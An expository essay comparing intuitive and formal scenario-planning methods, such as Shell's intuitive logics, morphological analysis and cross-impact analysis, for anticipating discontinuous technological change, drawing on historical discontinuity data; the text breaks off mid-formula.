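# Formal and Intuitive Scenario Methods as Ways of Anticipating Discontinuous Technological Change

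## Scenario methods and what it means to anticipate a break

In planning, a scenario is a description of one possible future, written as part of a set of alternatives and normally given no probability. Governments, armies and large companies write scenarios when they have to commit money for decades and cannot tell which of several very different futures they will face. An oil company considering a new refinery might describe one future in which demand for fuel keeps growing, another in which governments tax fuel heavily, and another in which most cars no longer burn it, and then assess how the refinery would do in each.

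A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that someone can score afterwards. "Solar panels will cost under a dollar a watt by 2015, with a probability of 70 per cent" is a forecast. Given a hundred forecasts made at 70 per cent, a reader can check whether about seventy came true. A scenario in which solar panels become cheap cannot be scored this way, because its writer did not claim that it would happen or give it a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote in its 2014 glossary, which openmod, a network of energy modellers, reproduces, that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

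People in the field have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, searched the literature back to 1967 for sentences beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are". The 77 usable definitions they found mostly agree that a scenario concerns the future and the forces outside the planner's control, should be possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. Many also ask for internal consistency, meaning that the parts of the story must not contradict one another. Their library leaned towards the Shell style of scenario writing, so the stress on stories may partly reflect the sample. A scenario is plausible if the reader can follow the chain of causes and accept that it could happen, even without thinking it likely.

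### Why planners turned to scenarios

The term "scenario" came from the theatre by way of Hollywood. Herman Kahn, who brought it into planning, joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the US Air Force, as a young physicist in 1947. He specialised in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the odds of a complicated outcome by playing it out at random many times. Kahn explained the method with solitaire. Counting every possible shuffle would take more than a lifetime, but a player can estimate the odds of winning by playing a thousand hands and counting the wins.

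This expertise seems to have made Kahn suspicious of calculation. Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that Kahn saw that a simulation was only as good as the rules written into it. In a RAND paper of the 1950s, Kahn and a colleague, Irwin Mann, separated "statistical" uncertainty, where the odds are calculable, from "real" uncertainty, which concerns assumptions and objectives to which nobody can assign odds. Scenarios were Kahn's tool for real uncertainty. Each had to answer the question "Precisely how might some hypothetical situation come about, step by step?" and identify what each actor could do at each step to prevent the process, divert it or help it along.

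In 1961 Kahn left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which began selling the same way of thinking to companies in 1964. Companies were receptive. By the end of the 1960s, many corporate planners believed that their firms had spent millions on futures that would never come. Their forecasts extended recent figures for sales, energy use and national output, and could not represent a change of direction. Energy firms, for example, had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because of growth forecasts, and ended up with too much capacity. They had expected growth that did not arrive, rather than missed a new invention, so their failure is limited evidence that scenarios help firms anticipate major inventions.

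Shell was among Hudson's clients. Its planner Pierre Wack developed what scholars call intuitive logics, known here as the intuitive method, in which a group builds scenarios through discussion, causal reasoning and narrative. The method became famous after the oil shock of 1973. Hughes (2011) notes in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* that Kahn left no procedure that others could reproduce, and that some collaborators complained of a lack of rigour. The Shell approach did spread, through a matrix that the consultancy Global Business Network popularised. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), most practitioners do not know that this matrix is only one of more than two dozen techniques.

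### The formal lines

Formal methods list the factors that shape the future and the states each factor may take, then use explicit rules or scores to filter the combinations. The oldest, morphological analysis, goes back to the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, who in the 1940s laid out the possible types of jet engine by combining every option for every component. Scenario writers later applied the method to possible futures, removing any combination that contained two states they judged incompatible.

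Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, members of RAND's circle, developed cross-impact analysis in 1966. The Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method* describes the question behind it as whether forecasting could rest on "perceptions about how future events may interact". They first applied the technique in a game for Kaiser Aluminum, and Gordon and Hayward published an account of it in 1968. Experts give each event a probability, then judge how far each event would raise or lower the chances of the others, and a calculation combines these judgments into a joint result. Cross-impact scenarios can therefore carry probabilities, which most scenarios don't, and this brings them close to forecasts.

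In France, Gaston Berger founded a centre for the study of the future in 1957, and Pierre Massé carried its ideas into the national plan of the early 1960s. Unlike Kahn, who asked how the United States should respond to a hostile world, the French planners asked which future France wanted and how to bring it about. Michel Godet later made the French school more formal, adding matrices that trace indirect influences between factors and software that processes experts' probability estimates. According to Hughes, the main argument for these tools is that a computer can go through many combinations and find significant factors that a discussion would miss.

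*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts scenario methods into three main schools. For anticipating breaks, it is mostly enough to distinguish methods in which participants' judgement decides which futures get written up from those in which an explicit rule does. Real exercises often mix the two, as RAND's researchers were already doing in the 1950s because their models had gaps that only intuition could fill.

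### Measuring a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a break from the earlier path of change, large compared with progress at the earlier rate. The comparison with the earlier rate is what makes the idea measurable. Suppose the last record in some technology was x₀ in year t₀, progress had been running at r units a year, and a new record x₁ arrives in year t₁. The size of the jump, in years, is

(x₁ − x₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀),

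that is, the years of ordinary progress gained, less the years that actually went by. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same sum works on logarithms.

The example and the method come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that the research group revised until 2020. The researchers wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a starting point for thinking about artificial intelligence. They called a jump substantial if it equaled ten years of progress at the earlier rate, large if it equaled a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell outside it.

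The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, illustrates the measure. Until then, passenger liners held the speed record for the crossing. They had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years and had reached roughly 26 knots by 1909. Alcock and Brown crossed in a converted bomber at 106 knots. AI Impacts put the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies that liners had been gaining a little under a quarter of a knot a year.

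The totals look like this:

| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of ten years or more | 20 |
| Trends with at least one large, robust jump | 12 (32%) |
| Events behind all the jumps | 63 |
| Events behind the large, robust jumps | 10 |

The 32 per cent is roughly an upper limit, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds that the data are patchy and the method involves many judgement calls, but would be surprised if better work changed the list of ten events by more than three.

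The yearly rate is more useful to a planner. Averaged over the trends, it was about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years. At that rate, a company that depends on thirty technological trends and uses twenty-year scenarios should expect 0.6 large jumps over those 600 trend-years. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a rate about five times lower, and an expectation nearer 0.1. Both figures are rough. The choice of trends pushes them up, while the long, thinly documented early centuries pull them down, since most of the jumps came after 1800. Even so, they suggest that a typical scenario exercise may never meet a large break, but that a firm exposed to many trends should not ignore the possibility.

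How big a jump looks also depends on what is measured. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was some two thousand years ahead of the earlier trend for sending a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but were not clearly cheaper for the same effect. The assumed past trend matters too. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating, as the figures for warships suggest. An organisation has to care about the measure its business depends on, and a change may be abrupt on that measure even if engineers had watched it coming for twenty years.

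### Four kinds of surprise

Writers on scenarios tend to group all large surprises together, which makes a method's record look broader than it is. In a technological break, a new device or process moves some measure of performance far off its trend, as nuclear weapons did. In a price shock, the price of an existing good suddenly rises or falls sharply, as the price of oil did in 1973. In a political shock, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, the political actors or the rules they operate under change. A planner who foresaw an oil embargo by studying the interests of exporting countries has shown skill at reading governments, but that is little evidence that the same planner would have foreseen the transistor.

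The remaining kind is the hidden break, which occurs when several ordinary trends combine. The Atlantic flight is an example. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner six years later, but only for a few hundred feet. Aircraft then improved in both speed and range, but the gains in speed made no difference to ocean crossings until range reached some 1,600 miles, when they all took effect at once. Grace sees the same pattern in the intercontinental missile. A ballistic projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest Atlantic distance, so the first missile to make the crossing was bound to far exceed the existing speed record. Anyone following the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have foreseen this. Hidden breaks are the most promising target for any scenario method, because the trends are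 visible beforehand and someone only has to combine them.

Grace also noticed that breaks tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in rate at some point, and in 14 of those a change in rate coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known working temperature of superconductors went from around 30 kelvin in 1986 to around 125 by 1988, and continued upward. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a scenario that treats a break as a single step, followed by a return to the old rate of progress, will badly misstate the size of the change even if it includes the right event.

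### Inclusion, timing and preparedness

Whether an exercise anticipated a break involves three questions: whether any of its scenarios included the break (inclusion), whether the writers placed it at about the right date and size (timing), and whether the organisation acted on it (preparedness).

A hypothetical maker of diesel delivery vans writes four scenarios in 2005, running to 2030. In one, batteries become cheap, cities close their centres to diesel, and electric vans have a fifth of the market by 2027. Batteries actually become cheap in 2016, and electric vans have two thirds of the market five years later. The exercise passes on inclusion but fails on timing, because the scenario got both the date and the size of the shift wrong. Whether the firm was prepared depends on how the board responded. If the scenario persuaded it to design a chassis that could take either an engine or a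 battery pack, the firm was prepared despite the wrong date. It would have been unprepared, even with the right date, if the board had simply kept building diesel vans.

Inclusion is the easiest test to pass, especially for a large set of scenarios. Six factors with four states each give 4,096 combinations, and a list of all of them contains nearly any future that the factors can express. To count as anticipated, the break must be among the handful of futures that someone wrote up and a decision-maker read.

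How accurately a scenario must date a break depends on how long the organisation needs to respond. If a firm takes six years to develop a new van, a scenario that puts the break two years too late may lead it to lose its market, while the same error does no harm for an event 25 years away.

Preparedness matters most to the organisation but is the hardest to attribute to a scenario method. A firm with large cash reserves may survive a break that none of its scenarios contained, and another may have acted wisely for reasons its planners never wrote down.

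### Why looking back is hard

Few scenario exercises are open to inspection. Companies treat their scenarios as private, and the Hudson Institute reserved its reports and seminars for members who paid between $5,000 and $25,000 to join. The public often sees a summary that somebody wrote later, knowing how things turned out.

The exercises people remember are also a biased sample. A company that foresaw a crisis and prospered makes a good story, and its planners go on to write books and advise other firms, while companies whose scenarios missed the crisis have little reason to mention them. Fosbrook argues that a business publishing industry with a stake in the method promoted the success of Shell's scenarios, although any direct link to better strategy or profits was questionable.

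Vagueness also makes scenarios hard to judge. A scenario in which "new technologies transform the energy system" fits solar power, fracking, nuclear fusion and several things that never happened, so a judge who knows the outcome will find it in the text. A fairer test is whether the scenario describes what happened better than it describes two or three other developments that were just as conceivable at the time. Many well-known scenarios would probably do poorly on this test.

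Scenarios are hard to evaluate partly because breaks are rare. If a company should expect well under one large technological jump in twenty years, a scenario set without one will often turn out to have been right. Studying only the periods in which a break occurred would count the misses but leave out the false alarms, the scenarios of upheaval that led firms to spend money on futures that never came. Planners took up scenarios in the 1960s partly because forecasts had led to the same kind of wasted spending.

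Scenarios can also affect whether the events they describe happen. Kahn wrote about nuclear war partly to show how governments might avoid one, and the French planners wrote about futures they hoped to bring about. If a warning prevents a break, the exercise looks like a false alarm when judged by the test of inclusion.

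## The case for intuitive scenarios

Wack and his colleague Edward Newland developed Shell's way of writing scenarios in the early 1970s, partly by trial and error. Consultants and academics later turned it into a procedure that any group of managers could follow in a series of workshops. Unlike Wack's practice, the procedure is organised around a step that he had tried early on and found of little use, and this difference matters for anticipating breaks.

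### The standard procedure

An outside facilitator usually runs the exercise with a team of senior managers. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the work into eight stages in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*. The team first agrees on the issue to examine and how many years ahead to look. Members then list the driving forces that could shape the issue, first alone and then together, using a checklist of politics, economics, society, technology, environment and law. One team's notes included how far older people would take up social networking and how quickly IT systems would become obsolete. An exercise often produces more than 200 such forces, according to Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) in *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*.

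In the third stage the team groups forces that influence one another into clusters. Interest rates, zoning rules, the supply of cheap derelict land and developers' interest in city centres might form one cluster, which the team names "level of growth in inner city housing". For each cluster the team defines two outcomes, as extreme as possible while still highly plausible. It then ranks the clusters by how much they would affect the issue and how uncertain their outcomes are. The two clusters with the highest combination of impact and uncertainty become the axes of a grid, and the four combinations of their outcomes become the four scenarios. In the last two stages the team lists the main features of each scenario, then splits into sub-groups that write the scenarios as stories, with events in order and reasons for what people do.

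Wack's team built an early grid of this shape in 1970, at Shell's French company. Natural gas, recently developed in France and the Netherlands, was the only fuel that could compete with oil, and nobody knew how much of it there would be. Nor did anyone know whether France would keep an oil regime that favoured national companies and severely limited Shell's market share, or liberalise it to conform with European Community policy. Crossing the two uncertainties gave four futures, and it is easy to work out roughly what each meant for Shell:

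| | Oil regime liberalised | Oil regime unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Gas plentiful** | Free competition for a market that gas is eating into | A restricted share of a market that gas is eating into |
| **Gas scarce** | Free competition for a market with no serious rival fuel | A restricted share of a market with no serious rival fuel |

Once the stories are written, managers compare their options in a table, with a row for each strategy and a column for each scenario, and look for a strategy that does acceptably in every scenario. Teams usually do this informally, for instance with ticks and crosses, as Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) note in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*. In a stricter version, the team takes each objective in turn, such as profit or market share, ranks every pairing of strategy and scenario from best to worst, and adds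 up the ranks. With three strategies and four scenarios, the team ranks twelve pairings for each objective.

### Why Wack found the grid of little use

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, called such grids "first-generation" scenarios. The four French futures covered the obvious uncertainties, but the strategies they implied were equally obvious and conflicted with one another. Shell should expand if gas was scarce and the market open, and hold back if gas was plentiful and the market closed. Managers hardly needed scenarios to see this, and the grid gave them no reason to prepare for one future over another.

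Shell's top managers responded the same way to a later set of scenarios. One continued existing trends, one had oil-producing governments tripling their tax take, one assumed slow economic growth, and one gave coal and nuclear power a larger share of the energy market. The set covered a wide range and each scenario was internally consistent, but the managers could not see how to act on them. Wack did not think they were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million looking for oil that might not be there. For those decisions they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways of spreading the risk, whereas the scenarios gave them raw uncertainties and no means of judging them.

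Wack still thought the first-generation work was necessary, because tracing how the uncertainties affected one another showed that some of them were not uncertain.

### Rain that has already fallen

Wack called these "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. His example was a flood on the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper river, the water will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Someone in Benares who hears about the rain has about a week to prepare.

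Peter Schwartz, a later head of Shell's scenario team, listed places to look for predetermined elements, including things that change slowly, such as population and infrastructure, and things already in the pipeline, such as the number of teenagers in ten years' time, all of whom have been born. In technology, the idea best fits the hidden break, because the trends that will combine to cause it are already under way.

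To find predetermined elements in the oil market, Wack's group studied the interests of each party in turn. In all the 1971 scenarios, the number of years that Iran's reserves would last was going to drop fast, so Iran would come to gain more from raising prices than from pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia had ample oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. By the oil companies' logic, the Saudis would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985, and Wack's group concluded that no Saudi government could justify that at home. The group found no major exporter with both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the proceeds. Indonesia, with its large population and enormous need for money, might have supplied all the oil the forecasts required if it had had Saudi Arabia's reserves. Whether producers would hold back output had seemed uncertain, but the group now thought they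 were bound to.

Wack argued that managers act on a mental picture of the world built from experience, and that a study which leaves this picture unchanged will be like "water on a stone". He learned this at Shell in 1972. The audience appreciated his team's long presentations, but over the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that a planner's real task was to change what managers believed, and that "decision scenarios", his term for scenarios that help people to act, had to do this.

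The 1972 set had already made a start by including scenarios that set out what would have to be true for the managers' existing view to hold. In the "three miracles" scenario, oil stayed plentiful only if explorers found large reserves everywhere at once, producing countries willingly depleted their oil for consumers' benefit, and no war, accident or surge in demand ever required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each province at 30 per cent. With five provinces and independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would have been 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. Managers who followed the reasoning could see that their own plans depended on this unlikely scenario.

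In the 1973 scenarios, the planners dropped the three miracles because they now regarded a disruption as predetermined, and they told each part of the business what it would mean for them. Refiners and marketers, for example, were told that their business was about to become a low-growth industry. It is hard to tell how much this achieved. Wack reported that the 1973 scenarios did reach managers, but also that the oil embargo that October convinced anyone who still had doubts. Shell did keep up the practice. Harvard Business Review (2013) counted 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates by its planners.

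### Causes that nobody has listed

The main argument for the intuitive method grows out of this experience. Its defenders hold that a break comes from a cause nobody has listed. Combining listed factors may yield thousands of futures, but none of them will include that cause. Someone has to understand the situation well enough to notice it. The organisation then has to take the warning seriously, and a good story is more likely to persuade it than one row in a long table. On this view, enumeration provides neither understanding nor persuasion, so planners should spend their time on those instead.

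The economist G. L. S. Shackle gave the argument a theoretical basis. Nobody who faces a unique decision has a complete list of the possible outcomes, so nobody can properly assign them probabilities. Suppose a planner gives three outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and then thinks of a fourth. Its probability has to come out of the other three, although nothing about them has changed. Shackle proposed instead rating how hard each outcome is to believe. These ratings need not add up to a fixed total, so the planner can add an outcome without changing the others' ratings. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) attributes surprises to the gap between what analysts know at the time and everything that will turn out to matter.

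The argument for intuitive scenarios seems strongest for inventions. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Wright and Goodwin, 2009) borrows an example from Nassim Taleb. A medieval scholar asked to forecast the distant future would have had to think of electricity, aeroplanes and the atomic bomb, and anyone who knew enough to forecast them could almost have started building them. Wright and Goodwin reply that planners can still anticipate developments in general terms, because inventions serve human needs that change little. They reasoned that if some unknown event ended international air travel, managers would still need to meet, so video conferencing would grow hugely. The COVID-19 pandemic had roughly this effect in 2020.

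But discussion cannot supply an unlisted cause either if nobody in the room thinks of it. The intuitive method has an advantage only where talk and study bring up causes that a listing exercise would miss. Wack's insight came largely from working out reserves, income and imports country by country, which a patient user of a formal method could also have done. His case also concerned a price shock rather than an invention.

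Insight and persuasion can also conflict. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) report that senior leaders at Shell took more ownership of the later scenarios, which had far deeper impact but were perhaps less farsighted. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite experience at NASA's Johnson Space Center. After a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005, a team from outside the leadership wrote three futures, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the set and wrote their own, which kept to the traditional assumptions.

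The idea of linking partners spread anyway, and according to the study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, it led to later alliances and a new post of chief technologist. The exercise clearly meets the inclusion criterion. Whether it prepared the centre is harder to judge, because the study's lead researcher had spent more than thirty years at NASA, and the growth of commercial spaceflight might have led to the same changes without the scenarios.

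### What two axes leave out

Some of the sharpest critics of the standard procedure teach it and helped develop it. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright complain that simplified accounts, written to make the method accessible, have helped turn it into an off-the-shelf tool with which managers "tick the box". Teams brainstorm forces, cluster them and move on, and do little work on what is predetermined and why. The three critics would put most of the effort into research before anyone starts writing scenarios, which is closer to what Wack did.

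The grid also leaves out a great deal. Suppose a team has ten clusters, each with two outcomes, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible futures. With two clusters as axes, each corner of the grid covers 256 of them, and the sub-group that writes up the corner picks one. The team could have drawn 45 different grids from the same clusters, and Wright and Goodwin point out that other choices might have led to quite different scenarios. The team may well discard a break when it ranks the clusters. A maker of diesel vans in 2005 could have had battery costs among its 200 notes, but it would probably have ranked fuel tax and economic growth higher.

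Wright and Goodwin suggest a worksheet of questions, such as what the scenarios leave out and whether competitors or customers would see the matter differently. They would also keep a separate list of crises and windfalls that fit no scenario, some of them supplied by a "red team" that plays an adversary trying to damage the organisation. Wright and Cairns would build disagreement into the procedure. In devil's advocacy, one sub-group attacks another's scenario, and in dialectical inquiry the sub-groups prepare rival versions and debate the assumptions behind them.

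In 1989, David Schweiger and colleagues compared both techniques with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Wright, Cairns and colleagues report that participants rated both techniques more highly for the quality of the outcome and for how well the group questioned its assumptions. However, these were the opinions of people who had just taken part, and Wright and Goodwin acknowledge that research on these techniques has examined their perceived value, not whether the underlying forecasts were right.

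### The pull of the familiar

When people reason forward from the present, they tend to follow causal stories they already know. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns call this "downhill thinking" and expect it to yield plausible scenarios with few surprises. Frances O'Brien found that participants in scenario exercises regularly emphasised exchange rates, interest rates and economic growth, along with whatever the media were currently worried about. Forward reasoning also excludes events that have no visible causal path from the present. In exercises run for a British defence company, participants sometimes proposed meteor strikes and alien invasions. The procedure cannot accommodate either, and it offers no clear rule for telling a far-fetched event from one that only seems far-fetched.

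In *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis of causation*, Derbyshire and Wright (2017) trace part of the trouble to a narrow idea of cause. Teams mostly look for one event that sets off another, which Aristotle called an efficient cause. Derbyshire and Wright propose that teams also consider what things are made of, which laws and structures help or block action, and what powerful people want. For the van maker, that might mean a new battery chemistry, a city's rules on diesel and a rival's ambition to enter the market. Different combinations of these could lead to the same future, so a team that watches only for the opening event of its own story may miss that future arriving by another route. In *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, MacKay and Stoyanova (2016) drew on this wider scheme in an exercise on the future of Scotland and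 the United Kingdom before the 2014 referendum. The exercise shows that a team can work with the scheme, but it would take a comparison with the standard procedure to find out whether the scheme helps teams identify more causes.

Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright propose that scenario teams counter familiarity by studying past surprises in their industry. A team would trace the industry's turning points, find out what people expected at the time and why they were wrong, and consider what might have happened instead. The authors do not report a trial of the proposal, and they acknowledge that the evidence for scenario work in general is thin. Much of it consists of consultants' anecdotes. A few academic studies have found effects on managers' decision-making styles, and one found preliminary signs of better company performance in two small samples.

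Role-playing has had a more demanding test than devil's advocacy, whose ratings did not measure accuracy. In a 2002 study by Kesten Green, university students played the parties in six conflicts, and their groups accurately forecast how the conflicts would end. Wright and Goodwin use this to argue for putting stakeholders' interests at the centre of scenario writing, much as Wack did with the oil producers. But Green's study concerned how people behave once a conflict is under way, so it is little guide to whether role-playing would help a team think of a new technology.

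### Reaching the extremes

The fourth stage of the procedure calls for extreme but plausible outcomes, and the word "plausible" seems to limit how extreme people's choices are. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which individuals in a simulated exercise chose values to represent the extreme outcomes of clusters. Some had to choose "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones. The first two groups' values did not differ significantly, while the third group's were more extreme. A follow-up analysis showed that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. This is a problem for the intuitive method, whose defenders prefer plausibility to probability because it is supposed to broaden people's thinking.

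Changing one word is an easy fix, and it has experimental support. However, the participants worked individually, and the experiment measured how extreme their values were, not how well those values predicted events. Making the value of a listed force more extreme also doesn't add a force that nobody listed.

Wright and Goodwin's own remedy, backward logic, starts from the effects. The team estimates the best and worst results the organisation could plausibly achieve on objectives such as profit or market share, and lists what could cause them. It then widens the range and looks for causes of the new extremes. It repeats this until nobody can think of any, and writes down why. The van maker would start with the loss of two thirds of its market within five years and look for causes, which would make cheap batteries harder to overlook. Engineers use fault trees in a similar way, working back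 from a system's failure to the parts that could have caused it.

People are poor at filling in such trees because they overlook causes that nobody has pointed out to them. One remedy is to tell the team that the loss has already happened and ask them to explain it. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people came up with more causes when they treated an event as past rather than future. That is good evidence for using the prompt, though a longer list may still omit the cause that matters.

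Even a team that never finds the right cause can prepare for the effect. Wright and Goodwin recommend strategies that let the firm scale up or down, diversify what it sells or how it makes it, or insure against the worst losses. A chassis that takes either an engine or a battery pack is useful whatever drives customers away from diesel. Derbyshire and Wright (2014), in *Preparing for the future*, go further and propose a method to accompany scenario planning that leaves out causes altogether. Flexibility costs money even in years when no discontinuity occurs, and Wright and Goodwin found that the literature on crisis management did not address how to weigh the cost of preparing for every crisis against the benefit.

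## The case for formal scenarios

Defenders of formal methods think that discontinuities get lost among the futures a team never examines, because nobody can think through all of them. A team that crosses two axes describes four futures, but ten clusters with two outcomes each allow 1,024. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, considers a modest problem with ten factors. Each factor may influence nine others, which makes 90 possible influences, and about half of them matter in practice. Someone composing a scenario by reflection alone would have to weigh some 45 influences at once. George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can reliably handle about seven items at a time, and later research has put the number lower. With three states per factor, there are also 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which would take a team 123 eight-hour days to review at one minute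 each.

Weimer-Jehle concedes that human reasoning is deeper and more adaptable than an algorithm, but argues that an algorithm does better when many simple checks are more useful than a few deep ones, as in chess. Vanessa Schweizer, who has applied formal methods to climate scenarios, draws a parallel with psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl asked whether psychologists predict a person's behaviour better by discussing the case or by applying a fixed rule to the data, and the evidence has favoured the rule. The parallel is limited because psychologists could compare each prediction with what the person did and keep the rules that worked, whereas nobody can score a scenario this way. The psychological evidence therefore supports combining judgements by rule, but it is not evidence that the judgements are good.

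### Striking out impossible pairs

Morphological analysis uses the simplest rule. The team draws up a table of factors and their states, lists every combination that takes one state from each row, and strikes out any combination containing two states that cannot occur together. In 2005 the hypothetical maker of diesel vans might have drawn up this table:

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Battery cost | Stays high; falls slowly; collapses |
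| City rules | Diesel allowed; diesel taxed; diesel banned |
| Charging points | Few; many |
| Rival van makers | Stay with diesel; switch to electric |

The table gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Suppose the team judges three pairs of values impossible: rivals switching to electric vans while batteries stay expensive, rivals staying with diesel once cities ban it, and cities banning diesel while charging points are few. Each pair occurs in six combinations, but four combinations contain two of the pairs, so the team removes 14 and keeps 22.

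Nine of the 22 scenarios include a collapse in battery costs, which a two-axis team might have dropped when it ranked its clusters. A morphological table keeps every listed factor, along with its extreme states, until somebody gives a reason to remove it, which is an advantage for anticipating breaks. But a board cannot plan for 22 futures, so someone has to choose a few to write up, and that choice can still leave out a break.

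The pairwise rule saves more work as the table grows. With ten factors of three states each, there are 45 pairs of factors and nine pairs of states within each, so the team screens 59,049 combinations by making 405 judgements. Each pair struck out removes up to 6,561 combinations. The number left depends heavily on how strict the team is. If it struck out a tenth of the pairs at random, about 500 combinations would probably survive (59,049 × 0.9⁴⁵). If it struck out a fifth, only two or three would. Real teams don't strike out pairs at random, but two teams that differ slightly in what they call impossible may still end up with hundreds of futures in one case and a handful in the other.

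Because the team judges only pairs, a combination can survive even if three of its states cannot occur together. For example, a government might be able to afford any two of three large programmes but not all of them. The team also judges only whether states can coexist, a criterion that Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, contrasts with the direction of influence. Experts can agree that cheap batteries and a diesel ban are compatible without considering whether one would help bring about the other.

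### Events that change one another's odds

Gordon and Hayward's original cross-impact analysis does account for how events influence one another. Each event either happens by a given date or does not. Experts give each event an initial probability, then estimate how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. A computer picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens. If it does, the computer revises the probabilities of the events still undecided. It then picks another event and repeats the process until all are decided. Each run produces one scenario. After a thousand runs, analysts count how often each event and each combination of events occurred, much as Kahn counted winning hands of solitaire.

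A chain of unlikely events can come up in such a simulation even if no expert thought of the chain. The trouble lies in the numbers the experts supply. Suppose the van maker's experts give cheap batteries a 30 per cent chance and a ban on diesel a 40 per cent chance. They say that a ban would raise the chance of cheap batteries to 60 per cent, but that cheap batteries would have no effect on the ban. In runs where the computer settles the ban first, the probability of cheap batteries is

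0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42.

In runs where the battery outcome is decided first, the probability of cheap batteries stays at 0.30. The order is random, so cheap batteries occur in about 36 per cent of all runs, although the experts estimated 30 per cent.

Analysts may treat the extra six points as the effect of an interaction that the experts had overlooked. But if the experts already had a possible ban in mind when they said 30 per cent, the computer has counted it twice. Their figures would then imply that the chance of cheap batteries without a ban is only 10 per cent, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, and the computer should have lowered the probability to that level whenever the ban did not happen.

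Some sets of probabilities are inconsistent however they are interpreted. If the experts had put the chance of cheap batteries after a ban at 90 per cent, the chance of both a ban and cheap batteries would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent, which is more than the 30 per cent they gave cheap batteries overall.

Experts can make mistakes even with the milder figures. These imply a 24 per cent chance of both events, so if batteries are cheap, the probability of a ban is 0.24 / 0.30 = 80 per cent. Cheap batteries would not cause a ban, but they would be a sign that one had already happened, so experts who consider only causes and write down 40 per cent underestimate the conditional probability. With ten events, the group has to estimate 90 conditional probabilities, and if it does so one at a time it will almost certainly contradict itself.

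Analysts have tried to fix these problems. Turoff and Banuls (2011) describe a version in which a computer builds a consistent model from the estimates of one person or a group. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) develops a method that accepts several kinds of probabilistic statement about outcomes and how they depend on one another. But even coherent estimates about single events and pairs don't determine a full model. A full description of ten yes-or-no events takes 1,023 probabilities, and these estimates fix only 55 numbers, so someone has to choose among the many models that fit.

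### Adding up the pushes

Weimer-Jehle abandoned probabilities in cross-impact balance, a method he developed in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of Europe's electricity markets and published in 2006. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, recalls the criticism that expert judgements cannot support complex quantitative calculations. In his method, experts make only rough judgements, and the calculation is simple enough to do on paper.

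The experts choose the factors, typically 10 to 20, and give each one two to four states. For every pair of factors they then score how strongly each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a combination, a computer adds up the scores that its states give to every state of every factor. In symbols, if a combination gives factor i the state zᵢ, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score from that state to state l of factor j, the total for state l is

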